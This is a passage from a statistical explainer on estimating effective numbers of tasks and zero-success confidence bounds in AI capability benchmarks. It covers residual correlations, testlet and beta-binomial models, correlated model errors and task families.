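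The theory also assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is known, the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, describe two ways this can fail. The answer to one question may largely determine the answer to another, as when a questionnaire asks whether a person can walk several miles and then whether they can walk one. Alternatively, a group of questions may depend on an additional ability that the other questions don't require. Near-duplicate tasks resemble the first case, and task families that share a skill resemble the second.

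*Effects of Local Item Dependence on the Fit and Equating Performance* (Yen, 1984) introduced a measure called Q3 to detect such failures. The tester subtracts the predicted probability of a pass from each result (1 or 0), then correlates the residuals of two tasks across models. In the opening example, a strong model has a residual of +0.1 when it passes a task and −0.9 when it fails. The residuals of two unrelated tasks are uncorrelated, so Q3 is close to 0, whereas the correlation between the raw results was 0.64. The 100 tasks therefore count as 100 independent tasks again.

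Q3 has a small bias because the ability estimate and the residuals come from the same results. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of θ makes a model's expected number of passes equal to its actual number, so its residuals add up to zero. If n residuals with equal variance add up to zero, the average correlation between them must be −1/(n − 1), or −0.026 for 40 tasks. *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, in the manual for the testing software Winsteps, mentions Yen's suggestion of adding 1/(n − 1) to correct for this.

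The same constraint means that the average Q3 over all pairs can't show whether a suite has families. In the invented suite with siblings correlated at 0.5, suppose the tester removes ability in the simplest way, by subtracting each model's average score. Siblings then have a Q3 of 0.46, and tasks from different families have a Q3 of −0.08. The average over all pairs is −0.026, the same as for 40 independent tasks. The families show up only when siblings are compared with other pairs.

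Large families are also harder to detect than small ones, even though they reduce the effective number of tasks more. In the uneven version of the suite, with one family of 19 tasks and seven of 3, the true correlation between siblings is 0.5 in every family, but the same calculation gives a Q3 of 0.52 in the small families and only 0.22 in the large one. The large family supplies nearly half of every model's score, so subtracting the score removes much of what its tasks share.

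### A separate effect for each family

A tester who has a list of families can reduce this problem by estimating general ability and family effects together. Test designers call a set of questions about one reading passage a testlet, and Luo (2018), in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, gives the corresponding formula:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b − γ))).

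The new term γ has a separate value for each model and family. If a model is worse at password checkers than is typical for its general ability, its γ for that family is positive, which lowers its chance of success on all five tasks. The variance of γ across models measures the dependence between siblings. If that variance is zero, siblings are independent once θ is known.

Luo simulated tests with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For a task with a slope of 1 that a typical model of the given ability passes half the time, a variance of 1 corresponds to a correlation between siblings of only about 0.17. A correlation of 0.5 would require a variance between 7 and 8, so near-duplicate challenges could be much more dependent on each other than the questions on a shared reading passage for which test designers developed the method. Luo's simulations also had 500 to 2,000 test-takers, but few capability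 suites have results from that many models.

The bifactor model is more flexible than the testlet model because it gives each question one slope for general ability and another for its family's ability. One password checker can therefore depend on the shared step more than another does. Luo shows that the testlet model is the special case in which the ratio of the two slopes is the same for every question in a family.

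Both models need the families to be listed in advance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) modifies the bifactor model for AI by keeping the general ability and replacing the listed families with further abilities inferred from the results. Its fitting procedure pulls the estimates towards a single general ability, which makes them more stable when data are scarce. However, a tester looking for families could miss a small one if only a few AI models have been tested, because the procedure could absorb it into the general ability.

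### What remains in real benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted item response curves to five benchmarks, using results from at least 3,467 models for each. They wanted to shorten testing by choosing each question based on a model's earlier answers. To check the curves, they also reported residual correlations. The last column of the table converts the mean correlation into an effective number of tasks with the design-effect formula, treating each benchmark as one family.

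| Benchmark | Tasks | Mean residual correlation | Pairs more than 0.20 above the mean | Effective number implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 240 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 360 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 130 |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 82 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 80 |

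Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and that the few strongly linked pairs are probably due to shared templates or overlapping topics. A correlation of 0.004 is negligible for any one pair, but each HellaSwag task can be paired with 5,599 others, and at 0.004 per pair the design effect is 23.

These effective numbers are rough. Rounding alone allows values from about 210 to 270 for HellaSwag. Estimating ability from the same results pushes the mean down, so the real dependence could be greater. An error in the fitted curve's shape could push the mean up, because models of similar ability would then have the same prediction errors on many tasks, even if the tasks had no content in common. Li and colleagues had also removed tasks on which success was only weakly related to the total score. That makes sense for measuring one ability efficiently, but it could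 remove a whole family of tasks that tests a skill unrelated to the rest.

If the 1% rate of strongly linked pairs holds throughout HellaSwag, each of its 5,600 tasks is strongly linked to 56 others on average. By comparison, if all the tasks came in families of five, only 0.07% of pairs would be from the same family.

The 0.20 threshold has little theoretical basis. Christensen and colleagues found that researchers used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, and showed by simulation that the size of chance correlations depends on the number of questions and test-takers. They recommend simulating data without any dependence for each new test and comparing the real correlations with the simulated ones. With more than 3,000 models, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.02, so a pair at 0.10 is almost certainly linked too, but the table excludes it.

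Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks to compare six possible arrangements of abilities. They preferred the bifactor arrangement, which has one general ability and a further one for each benchmark. A strong general ability appeared whichever questions they sampled, and it rose with model size, but some pairs of questions remained linked under every arrangement. The more flexible arrangements could still fit well when they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, so benchmark labels account for only part of the links. Library labels in BigCodeBench had a similar weakness.

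Hardy and colleagues also found that some post-training practices improved the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but were associated with a lower ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. This could make residuals on the two benchmarks negatively correlated. Negative correlations cancel positive ones in an average over all pairs, which is another reason not to treat a mean near zero as evidence of independence.

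Some researchers control for a model's size instead of its estimated ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this reduced the average correlation between the subtasks of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tests, from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size can differ widely in training data and methods, so controlling for size leaves much of the variation in general ability. The remaining correlation therefore can't all come from shared content.

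An exploratory 2026 analysis directly estimated the effective number of problems in Omni-MATH, a large set of mathematics problems, using about 1,000 of them and 70 models. It measured how much residual correlations inflate the uncertainty of an ability estimate as the number of problems grows. The inflation grew almost linearly, as the design-effect formula predicts, and the slope implied an average residual correlation of 0.0008. At that correlation, 1,000 problems are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.0008), or about 556 independent ones. A second thousand would add only a little over 200 to the effective number, which could not exceed about 1,263 however many similar problems were added.

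The estimate of 0.0008 has a large sampling error. It is also about the same size as Q3's built-in bias, which is −0.001 for a test of 1,000 questions, so even a modest error in removing that bias would change the result considerably.

### Why one suite can be worth 3, 11 or 556 tasks

An effective number of several hundred seems to contradict the counts of axes for other benchmarks, many of which were below ten. Both can be right about the same suite. Suppose general ability gives every pair among 1,000 tasks a correlation of 0.3, and the residual correlation is 0.0008 as in Omni-MATH. The total correlation is then 0.3006, and the three calculations give:

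| What the tester wants to know | Correlation used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much average scores vary among models | 0.3006 | 3.3 |
| In how many directions models differ | 0.3006, squared | 11 |
| How precisely the suite measures one model's ability | 0.0008 | 556 |

The first two results are small because the models differ so much in general ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component accounts for about half the variance in scores across a large collection of benchmarks. A second component, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from others, is borderline significant. When one component accounts for half the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 4, however many benchmarks there are.

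The small effective numbers of tasks also depend on which models the tester includes. In the opening example, dropping the weak half of the models would reduce the correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0 and raise the effective number from 1.6 to 100, without any change to the tasks. Correcting for ability makes the result less sensitive to the mix of strong and weak models, but the residuals still depend on which models were tested.

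### From many models to one

A tester needs a further assumption to get from residual correlations to the claim that a model lacks a capability. The correlations come from many models attempting one fixed set of tasks, whereas the claim concerns one model and the many tasks someone might give it.

Holland (1990) distinguishes two readings of a probability in item response theory. On the "stochastic subject" reading, a 30% chance of passing means that a particular model would pass in 30% of repeated runs. On the random sampling reading, it means that 30% of models with the same ability would pass. If a model attempts two tasks in separate runs with no shared memory, chance on one run can't affect the other, so on the stochastic subject reading the results are uncorrelated once both probabilities are known. A positive Q3 therefore reflects lasting differences between models of equal ability.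 Those that can do the first task are more likely than the others to be able to do the second.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that measurement models built on differences between people do not apply to the individual person. To infer what causes one person's answers, a researcher has to model the processes within that person. The Omni-MATH analysis avoids this requirement by assuming that the model under test behaves like a random mixture, as if each use drew a different model at random. No real model works like that, so the assumption needs some other justification.

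To see what would justify it, imagine a table with families as rows and models as columns, and a mark wherever the model can do the step that a family's tasks share. Residual correlations depend on how the marks vary along the rows, while a claim about one model on new families depends on how they vary down its column. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that every model can do the shared step in half the families and completes each task in those families 90% of the time. Within one model, ρ is 0.82, and the 40 tasks are worth 9.4 independent ones for predicting its average on new families.

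If each model can do a different, randomly chosen half of the families, tasks in the same family correlate at about 0.82 across models, as they do within each model, and the tester's estimate of the effective number of tasks is roughly right. But if every model fails the same four families, the 20 tasks in those families never vary and drop out of the calculation. Results on the other 20 are independent, so their residual correlations are about zero, and the tester concludes that the suite has no dependent tasks. Within each model, ρ is still 0.82, and the 40 tasks are still equivalent to only 9.4 independent tasks for predicting performance on new families.

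The error arises because item response theory gives each task its own difficulty and subtracts it, which also removes whatever makes a family of tasks hard for every model. This is appropriate for measuring a model's ability with tasks of known difficulty. But nobody knows in advance how hard new families will be, so for them the subtraction removes part of the dependence that matters. Nguyen and Fithian's model of METR's tasks keeps this part as the family's shared difficulty.

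Residual correlation across models can therefore stand in for ρ within one model if two conditions hold. First, any difficulty that a family has for all models must be negligible, or the tester must add it back. Second, the remaining strengths and weaknesses must vary as much between families within one model as between models within one family. The first condition probably fails often. In Wei and colleagues' household tests, for example, the same templates tended to be easy or hard for all the models. When this condition fails, an effective number calculated from residuals is too high for a claim about new families.

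The second condition fails when some models have a habit that others lack. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on BBH. In one BBH subtask, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for the other 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, while calme got 91% of the "Yes" questions and 92% of the "No" questions right.

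BgGPT's 250 results amount to a single observation of its answering habit, and its score of 49% mostly reflects the mix of correct answers. Calme's results barely change with which answer is correct, so they show no sign of this kind of dependence. A correlation averaged over all 1,348 models would be too low for BgGPT and too high for calme. The habit might also be absent under another scoring method, since Luo and colleagues found in a separate experiment that the scoring method affects how strongly results group by correct answer.

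The same mismatch occurs in people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on participants who did a set of cognitive tasks as part of their daily routine for about half a year. The pattern of correlations within individuals varied from person to person and differed from the pattern between people. The two would match only if everyone had the same internal pattern and it stayed constant over time. The second requirement is less of a worry for AI because a released model's weights do not change from day to day, but the first can fail badly, as it does with BgGPT and calme.

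Even the general ability that accounts for most of the differences between models may not be a single ability within a model. Epoch AI suggests that one underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or that developers may be improving many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. In the second case, a developer that neglected cybersecurity could produce a model whose failures on security tasks are far more correlated than you would expect from other models' results.

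A model that has failed every task is the hardest case. Its ability estimate has no lower limit, and its predicted chance of passing is close to zero on every task, so its residuals are also close to zero. Li and colleagues left out the weakest models because such results made their estimates unstable. The tester can therefore measure residual correlations only from models that could pass some of the tasks, and siblings that are nearly independent for those models may be strongly linked for a weaker one.

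## How far can an estimate from few and related models be trusted?

A correlation measured across models is only as reliable as the set of models used, which is often small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks for AI agents from one public leaderboard, each with results from 13 to 34 models.

With so few models, unrelated tasks often have similar patterns of passes and failures by luck. The correlation between two unrelated tasks is zero on average, but its typical size is about 1/√N for N models, or 0.28 for 13 models. The participation ratio squares every correlation, so these accidents add up instead of cancelling. Among T unrelated tasks there are roughly T² pairings, each adding about 1/N to the sum of squared correlations, and each task adds 1 for its correlation with itself. The ratio is therefore about

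T² / (T + T²/N) = TN / (T + N).

*BenchScope* uses this formula as its baseline for random data. The formula gives 9.8 for 40 unrelated tasks and 13 models. A thousand unrelated tasks with the same 13 models would give only 12.8, because the ratio can't exceed the number of models.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general relationship for brain recordings, where researchers can measure only some neurons' responses to some images. For a fixed list of tasks, it reduces to

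1 / observed ratio ≈ 1 / true ratio + 1 / N.

The invented suite of 8 families of 5 tasks, with siblings correlated at 0.5, has a true ratio of 20, half that of 40 unrelated tasks. With 13 models, the observed ratios would be about 7.9 and 9.8, so the twofold difference would shrink to about 25%. A tester can correct for this by subtracting 1/N, where N is the number of models, from the reciprocal of the observed ratio, but the correction magnifies chance errors. If the observed ratio were 8.9 instead of 7.9, the corrected ratio would be 28 instead of 20.

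The bias comes from products in which the same row or column of the matrix appears twice, and Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves those products out. They can also remove noise in individual results by multiplying results from two separate runs, which would suit agents that pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But they assume that rows and columns are independent random draws, which is not true of the models on a leaderboard.

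### More tasks or more models?

An average of unsquared correlations avoids this bias because chance correlations of opposite sign cancel, but it can still be very imprecise. The Omni-MATH analysis estimated the mean residual correlation from subsets of the problems, using 70 models. The last column of the table shows the largest effective number possible, however many similar problems are added, for correlations within one standard deviation of the estimate.

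| Problems | Mean residual correlation | Standard deviation | Limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 | 170 to infinity |
| 200 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 400 to 2,000 |
| 800 | 0.0012 | 0.00025 | 690 to 1,050 |

To see where the error comes from, suppose the tester adds up each model's residuals and measures how much the totals vary between models. The mean correlation ρ follows from how far this variance exceeds the variance that independent tasks would produce. A variance estimated from N models has a relative error of about √(2/N), which is 17% for 70 models. The standard error of ρ from n tasks is therefore roughly

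√(2/N) × (1/n + ρ).

If ρ is 0.0008, the formula gives 0.0035, 0.0010 and 0.00035 for the three rows, roughly in line with the table. Adding tasks shrinks 1/n but not ρ, so even with unlimited tasks the error would be 17% of ρ with 70 models, or 39% with 13, and only adding models can lower that limit.

Doubling the number of tasks helps more than doubling the number of models as long as nρ is below about 0.7. For Omni-MATH, this holds up to roughly 900 problems. In the invented suite, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.05, so nρ is 2 and doubling the number of models helps more.

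Rankings of agents have a similar limit. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* covers nine benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

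A mistake in the method can distort an estimate more than a small sample can. The first estimate in the Omni-MATH analysis was 0.0391, which would limit the effective number to about 26. The analyst had corrected for Q3's built-in bias by adding 1/(N − 1), with N set to the number of models (70) instead of the number of problems (roughly 1,000). This added 0.0145 instead of 0.001, which explains about a third of the first estimate. Measuring the bias empirically removed most of the rest and lowered the estimate to 0.0019. Giving more weight to informative problems lowered it to 0.0013, and the slope method gave the final 0.0008.

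Changing only the method raised the limit on the effective number from 26 to 1,263. A tester could catch an error this large by simulating results with no dependence between tasks, as Christensen and colleagues recommend, and checking that the whole calculation returns a value near zero.

### Checking BigCodeBench's 29 axes

Sha and Zhao checked their estimate of 28.9 effective axes for BigCodeBench in several ways and got very different numbers. In one check, they compared the real outcome matrix with 100 shuffled copies, made by randomly reassigning each task's passes and failures among the models. Shuffling preserves each task's difficulty but destroys any real link between tasks, so it shows how strong an axis can be by chance. Only eight of BigCodeBench's axes exceeded the 95th percentile from the shuffled copies. The first was 12 times as strong as expected from the shuffled data, but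 the eighth was only 3% stronger.

Sha and Zhao also split the 153 models into random halves 50 times and compared the axes from each half. The first axis correlated at 0.86 between halves and the second at 0.69, while later axes fell below 0.5. They put the number of reproducible axes at two or three, although these figures support only one firmly and a second marginally. The test is harsh, though, because each half has only about 76 models and two real axes of nearly equal strength can swap places from one half to the other. Such swaps are likely from the third axis onwards, where each of BigCodeBench's axes accounts for 2.2% of the variance or less.

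Sha and Zhao tested whether more models would change the ratio by recalculating it for increasing numbers of models and fitting the curve A × N / (N + h), where N is the number of models, A is the ratio for unlimited models, and h is the number of models at which the ratio reaches half of A. BigCodeBench had an A of 35.4 and an h of 35, while SWE-bench Verified had an A of 8.4 and an h of 7. They interpret the slow rise in BigCodeBench's ratio as a sign of rich structure that only a large and varied set of models can reveal.

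A simpler explanation is that any high ratio rises slowly as models are added. When h equals A, the curve is Chun and colleagues' formula in another form, and h and A are nearly equal for both benchmarks. With a true ratio of 35.4, that formula predicts 7.8 axes for ten models. Sha and Zhao got 7 when they cut the set to ten.

Having few models makes the ratio too low, but recording only passes and failures makes it too high. A single pass or failure is a noisy measure of ability, and the noise looks like extra axes, which is why the tetrachoric correction lowers the ratio. In simulations with 500 tasks and 100 models, Sha and Zhao found that the ratio was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities, and was most exaggerated when there were few abilities. A suite that measures a single ability might therefore appear to have nearly eight axes, about as many as SWE-bench Verified.

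For a tester with few models, shuffled copies of the same matrix are a better baseline than the number of tasks, because they have the same number of models, the same task difficulties and the same pass/fail scoring as the real data.

### Models can be near-duplicates too

All these formulas treat each model as a separate draw, but many models on a leaderboard are related. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Only 61 had a usable label for a single underlying model, and those 61 used 30 models. Nine scaffolds ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hardy and colleagues likewise count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

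Related models can make unrelated tasks look like a family. Suppose a matrix has 12 models, and six pass each of two unrelated tasks. If the models are independent, the chance that the same six pass both is 1 in 924. If the 12 are three near-identical versions of each of four base models, the chance that the same two base models pass both is 1 in 6. Clustering would then group many unrelated tasks.

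Related submissions are rarely exact copies. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Counting each base model only once would therefore discard information.

Models from different developers are also similar. *BenchScope* reports that the mean correlation between SWE-bench agents' results rose from 0.43 for early agents to 0.55 for later ones. Much of this correlation may come from task difficulty, since most agents solve easy tasks and fail hard ones.

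Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a measure that difficulty affects less. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where guessing would give 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. Not all of this agreement comes from the models' common origins, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

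Correlated errors are also ambiguous in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models, because an event that nobody could foresee produces an error in the same direction for every forecaster.

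Choosing models from different developers reduces the similarity only somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge claims from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a smaller gap on a hard multiple-choice test, where models' answers correlated at 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

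In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used such correlations to calculate an effective number of models. Nine models from seven families classified the relationship between pairs of sentences, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. By the design-effect formula, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise this number above 2.6. Shuffling errors among items of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06, so difficulty seemed to explain little of the original correlation. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which may not capture what makes an item hard for AI models.

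A tester should not use 2.2 as N in the participation ratio formulas. Groups of models that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest distort the correlations between tasks, but similarity shared equally by every pair of models does not, because centring each task subtracts what all models have in common.

A tester can check whether an estimate depends on any one developer's models by leaving out each developer's models in turn. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports such a test with 122 models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Estimates of each question's difficulty, and of how well it separates strong from weak models, stayed relatively stable. That is encouraging, but these are properties of single questions, while an effective number depends on about half a million pairs of questions. A tester could apply the same check to the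 effective number.

### Tasks that every model fails

Tasks on which every model has the same result drop out of these calculations, and the number that drop out depends on which models are included. Liu and colleagues found that results vary on 468 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks across all 134 submissions, but on only 164 among the top ten. Those ten agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51.

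Adding weaker models restores variation mainly on the easy tasks. The weakest submission solved only two tasks, so including all 134 submissions reduces the number of universally solved tasks from 285 to at most two. But results still don't vary on 32 tasks, at least 30 of which no submission solved. Only a stronger model or more help for the existing models could make these unsolved tasks informative.

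Some of the unsolved tasks may also be faulty. Human annotators judged that 14% of the 51 tasks, or about seven, would take under 15 minutes to fix. Liu and colleagues argue that defects can't explain the overall pattern, because the unsolved tasks generally had longer estimates than the solved ones. Still, a quick task that no leading agent solves is worth inspecting, since a broken test fails every model regardless of ability.

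Problems that every model fails can be more common than correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model with one shared factor, fitted to the average tetrachoric correlation between models, predicts 2.1%. Chen mistakenly fitted it to ordinary pass/fail correlations in an earlier version of the analysis, which gives only 0.16%. The excess is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that some cause of failure affects all the models at once. Dropping those problems from an analysis of task correlations would remove the clearest evidence of that cause.

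Tasks that almost every model fails cause a different problem. Suppose that exactly one of 13 models passes each of two tasks. The correlation between the tasks can only be 1, if the same model passes both, or −0.08, if different models do. If one strong model were the only one to solve ten unrelated hard tasks, those tasks would look like ten copies of one task.

Changes in variance can also make a suite look less varied over time. Sha and Zhao report that SWE-bench Verified's effective number of axes fell by 28% as agents improved, although one of their chart captions gives 17%. There was no decline on the 70 tasks whose variance had changed little, so at least part of the fall came from tasks that most agents had begun to solve.

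### Partial credit and milestones

Giving partial credit within a task can restore some variation in scores. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges that require taking full control of another computer. In preliminary tests no model captured a final flag, so pass/fail scoring would have shown only failures. The study used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining initial access. Average completion then ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for the strongest.

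A tester could correlate these scores across models, but the sample is small. Ten unrelated challenges and ten models would give a participation ratio of only about 5. The scores also mostly reflect early steps, because the agents often made progress exploring the target and then got stuck. Two challenges might be correlated because both start with a scan for open services, even if capturing their flags requires unrelated exploits. But if two siblings share a late exploit that no model reached, it would not add to their correlation. A ρ estimated from partial credit could therefore be too high or too low for final success.

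Checkpoints within a challenge should not count as separate tasks either. Each of the ten challenges has a single solution path, so a model that misses one checkpoint will usually miss all the later ones.

Scoring adds another source of correlation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used one AI model to summarise each run and another to award checkpoints. The best pair of models scored 0.72 for agreement with human raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but every pair that used one particular model for summaries agreed with the raters less than chance would predict. If the scorer consistently mis-scores one type of checkpoint, all challenges with that type of checkpoint will appear more closely related than they are.

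Testers can evaluate a model on the later steps of a task by starting it partway through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which the tester prepares the state at the start of each milestone and runs the model from there. The tester could then learn whether a model that can't find the flaw in a program can still exploit it. In a suite with task families, this would help the tester determine whether the model fails sibling tasks at the step they share.

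However, the prepared states must be representative. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need to assume that success at a milestone is never more likely in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier, and they can't check this from the test.

The milestones may also share a hidden cause. Suppose a model recognises the type of system it is attacking in one campaign out of ten, and passes both milestones in that campaign but neither in the others. Testing the milestones separately would show a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying them would give an estimated 1% chance of completing the task, when the true chance is 10%. If the model fails from every prepared state as well, the results again don't vary, and the tester must get ρ from another source.

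## What does failure on every task show when tasks come in families?

When a model fails all 40 tasks in the invented suite, its results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate ρ. The 40 failures would look the same whether the tasks were independent or were eight sets of exact duplicates.

The usual error bars also fail when every answer is wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* points out that the standard error of the average is then zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The standard correction for clusters still gives zero, because it adds up products of each result's deviation from the average, and those deviations are all zero. Resampling whole families doesn't help, because every resample contains only failures. A tester therefore has to assume a value for ρ or estimate it from other models' results.

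If the eight families are independent draws, the zero-success bound for n = 8 applies to whole families. With 95% confidence, the model would solve at least one task in no more than 31% of new families of five. This bound doesn't depend on ρ, so it holds whether the tasks within a family are near-duplicates or unrelated.

Only converting the family rate to a per-task rate requires ρ. If the model solves all five tasks in those 31% of families, its per-task success rate is also 31%. If siblings are independent, solving at least one task in 31% of families corresponds to a per-task rate of 7.2%.

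The upper bound on an error rate can depend a lot on the unit counted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tests how often an evaluation procedure accepts a signal where none exists. It found no such errors in 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate. Dividing the same components by operating regime gives 54 cells and a bound of 5.4%. The formal test used the 20 components, and the result still passed because the tolerance set in advance was 20%.

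### The beta-binomial bound

To get a bound per task when ρ is between 0 and 1, the tester needs a model of how success rates vary between families. The beta-binomial model draws each family's success rate from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. The average rate p and the within-family correlation ρ determine the shape. Results within a family are then independent draws at that family's rate.

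Suppose the model has already failed i siblings in a family. Under the beta-binomial model, its chance of solving the next one is

p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + iρ).

Each failure makes it more likely that the family has a low rate, so the chance falls as i grows. At ρ = 0.5 it is p for the first task, p/2 for the second, p/3 for the third, and so on. The probability of failing a whole family of five is therefore

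(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5).

When p is small, this is about 1 − p(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 1 − 2.28p, which is also the chance of failing 2.28 independent tasks. So a family of five counts as about 2.3 tasks, and the eight families together count as 18.3. The design effect would give 1.7 per family and 13.3 in total.

For the 95% bound, the chance of failing all eight families must be 5%, so the product for one family must be 0.05^(1/8), or 0.688. Solving for p gives 15.6%. Success is no longer very rare at that rate, so the effective number for total failure is slightly lower, at 17.7. Using the design-effect number of 13.3 in the formula for independent tasks would give a bound of 20%.

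Madden and Hughes (1999) worked out the same quantity for diseased crops in *An Effective Sample Size for Predicting Plant Disease Incidence*. It is the number of independent leaves that would give a plant the same chance of being disease-free as it has when disease clusters on some plants. They found that this number generally lies between the design-effect number and the actual number of leaves. Researchers can also use it to estimate the share of diseased leaves from the share of diseased plants, which is the same step as going from families to tasks.

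Measurements in banana fields show that extra plants in a group add less independent information as the group grows. *Incidence, Spatial Pattern and Temporal Progress of Fusarium Wilt of Bananas* reports that a square of 4 plants counted as 2.8 independent plants (70%), while a square of 36 counted as only 13.7 (38%).

The effective number for total failure exceeds the design-effect number because a single success is enough to rule out total failure. Further successes in the same family don't change that, but they add to the variance of the average score. When success is rare, the effective number for total failure is n divided by the average number of successes in families that have at least one. Under the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.5, that average is 2.2. The design effect, 3, is the same average with each family weighted by its number of successes, so it cannot be smaller.

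### The same ρ can give different bounds

The beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and nobody has established that success rates in capability suites follow it. An alternative is the earlier model with one shared step per family, in which a family's success rate is zero if the AI can't do the shared step and s if it can. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is 18.8% under this alternative, compared with 15.6% under the beta distribution.

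It is also the least favourable case, because no other spread of family rates with the same average and the same ρ makes total failure more likely. In the most favourable case, the model solves every task in some families and has the same low rate on all the rest, which gives a bound of 12.0%. So even a tester who knows that ρ is exactly 0.5 can only place the bound between 12.0% and 18.8%.

The table gives the bounds for the invented suite at other values of ρ.

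| ρ | Effective number for total failure (beta-binomial) | Beta-binomial bound | Least favourable bound | Bound from the design-effect number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 8.7% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 11.8% | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 15.6% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 20.4% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 27.1% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

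For this suite, the design-effect number is slightly too conservative at every ρ between 0 and 1, even compared with the least favourable case, but using it is a smaller mistake than treating the 40 tasks as independent.

The choice of distribution matters more in large families. When ρ = 0.5 and success is rare, a family of 100 counts as 5.2 tasks under the beta-binomial model but only 2 under the shared-step model. Under the beta distribution, many families have tiny success rates, which can be detected by testing many siblings. Under the shared-step model, a few failures make it likely that the AI system can't do the shared step, so further siblings add almost no evidence.

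### What Kaur asks testers to report

Kaur advises against using the effective number in an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which includes the zero-success bound as a special case. That interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, but an effective number is usually a fraction and matches only a variance. The mistake is easy to miss when there are no successes, because the formula still returns an answer for a fractional value such as n = 13.3.

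Instead, Kaur's reporting template includes two bounds, one from the exact interval on the actual number of trials and one that accounts for clustering. The second uses either the beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method for grouped data. For the invented suite at ρ = 0.5, a tester would report 7.2% and 15.6%, and readers would need to know that only the second applies to new families.

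The template also has fields for the unit that counts as one trial, the number of responses generated per prompt, ρ and the effective number. The tester may either estimate ρ from the run or give an upper bound. But the template is meant for runs with no harmful output, which contain no information about ρ, so the tester can only give an upper bound unless they look at other models.

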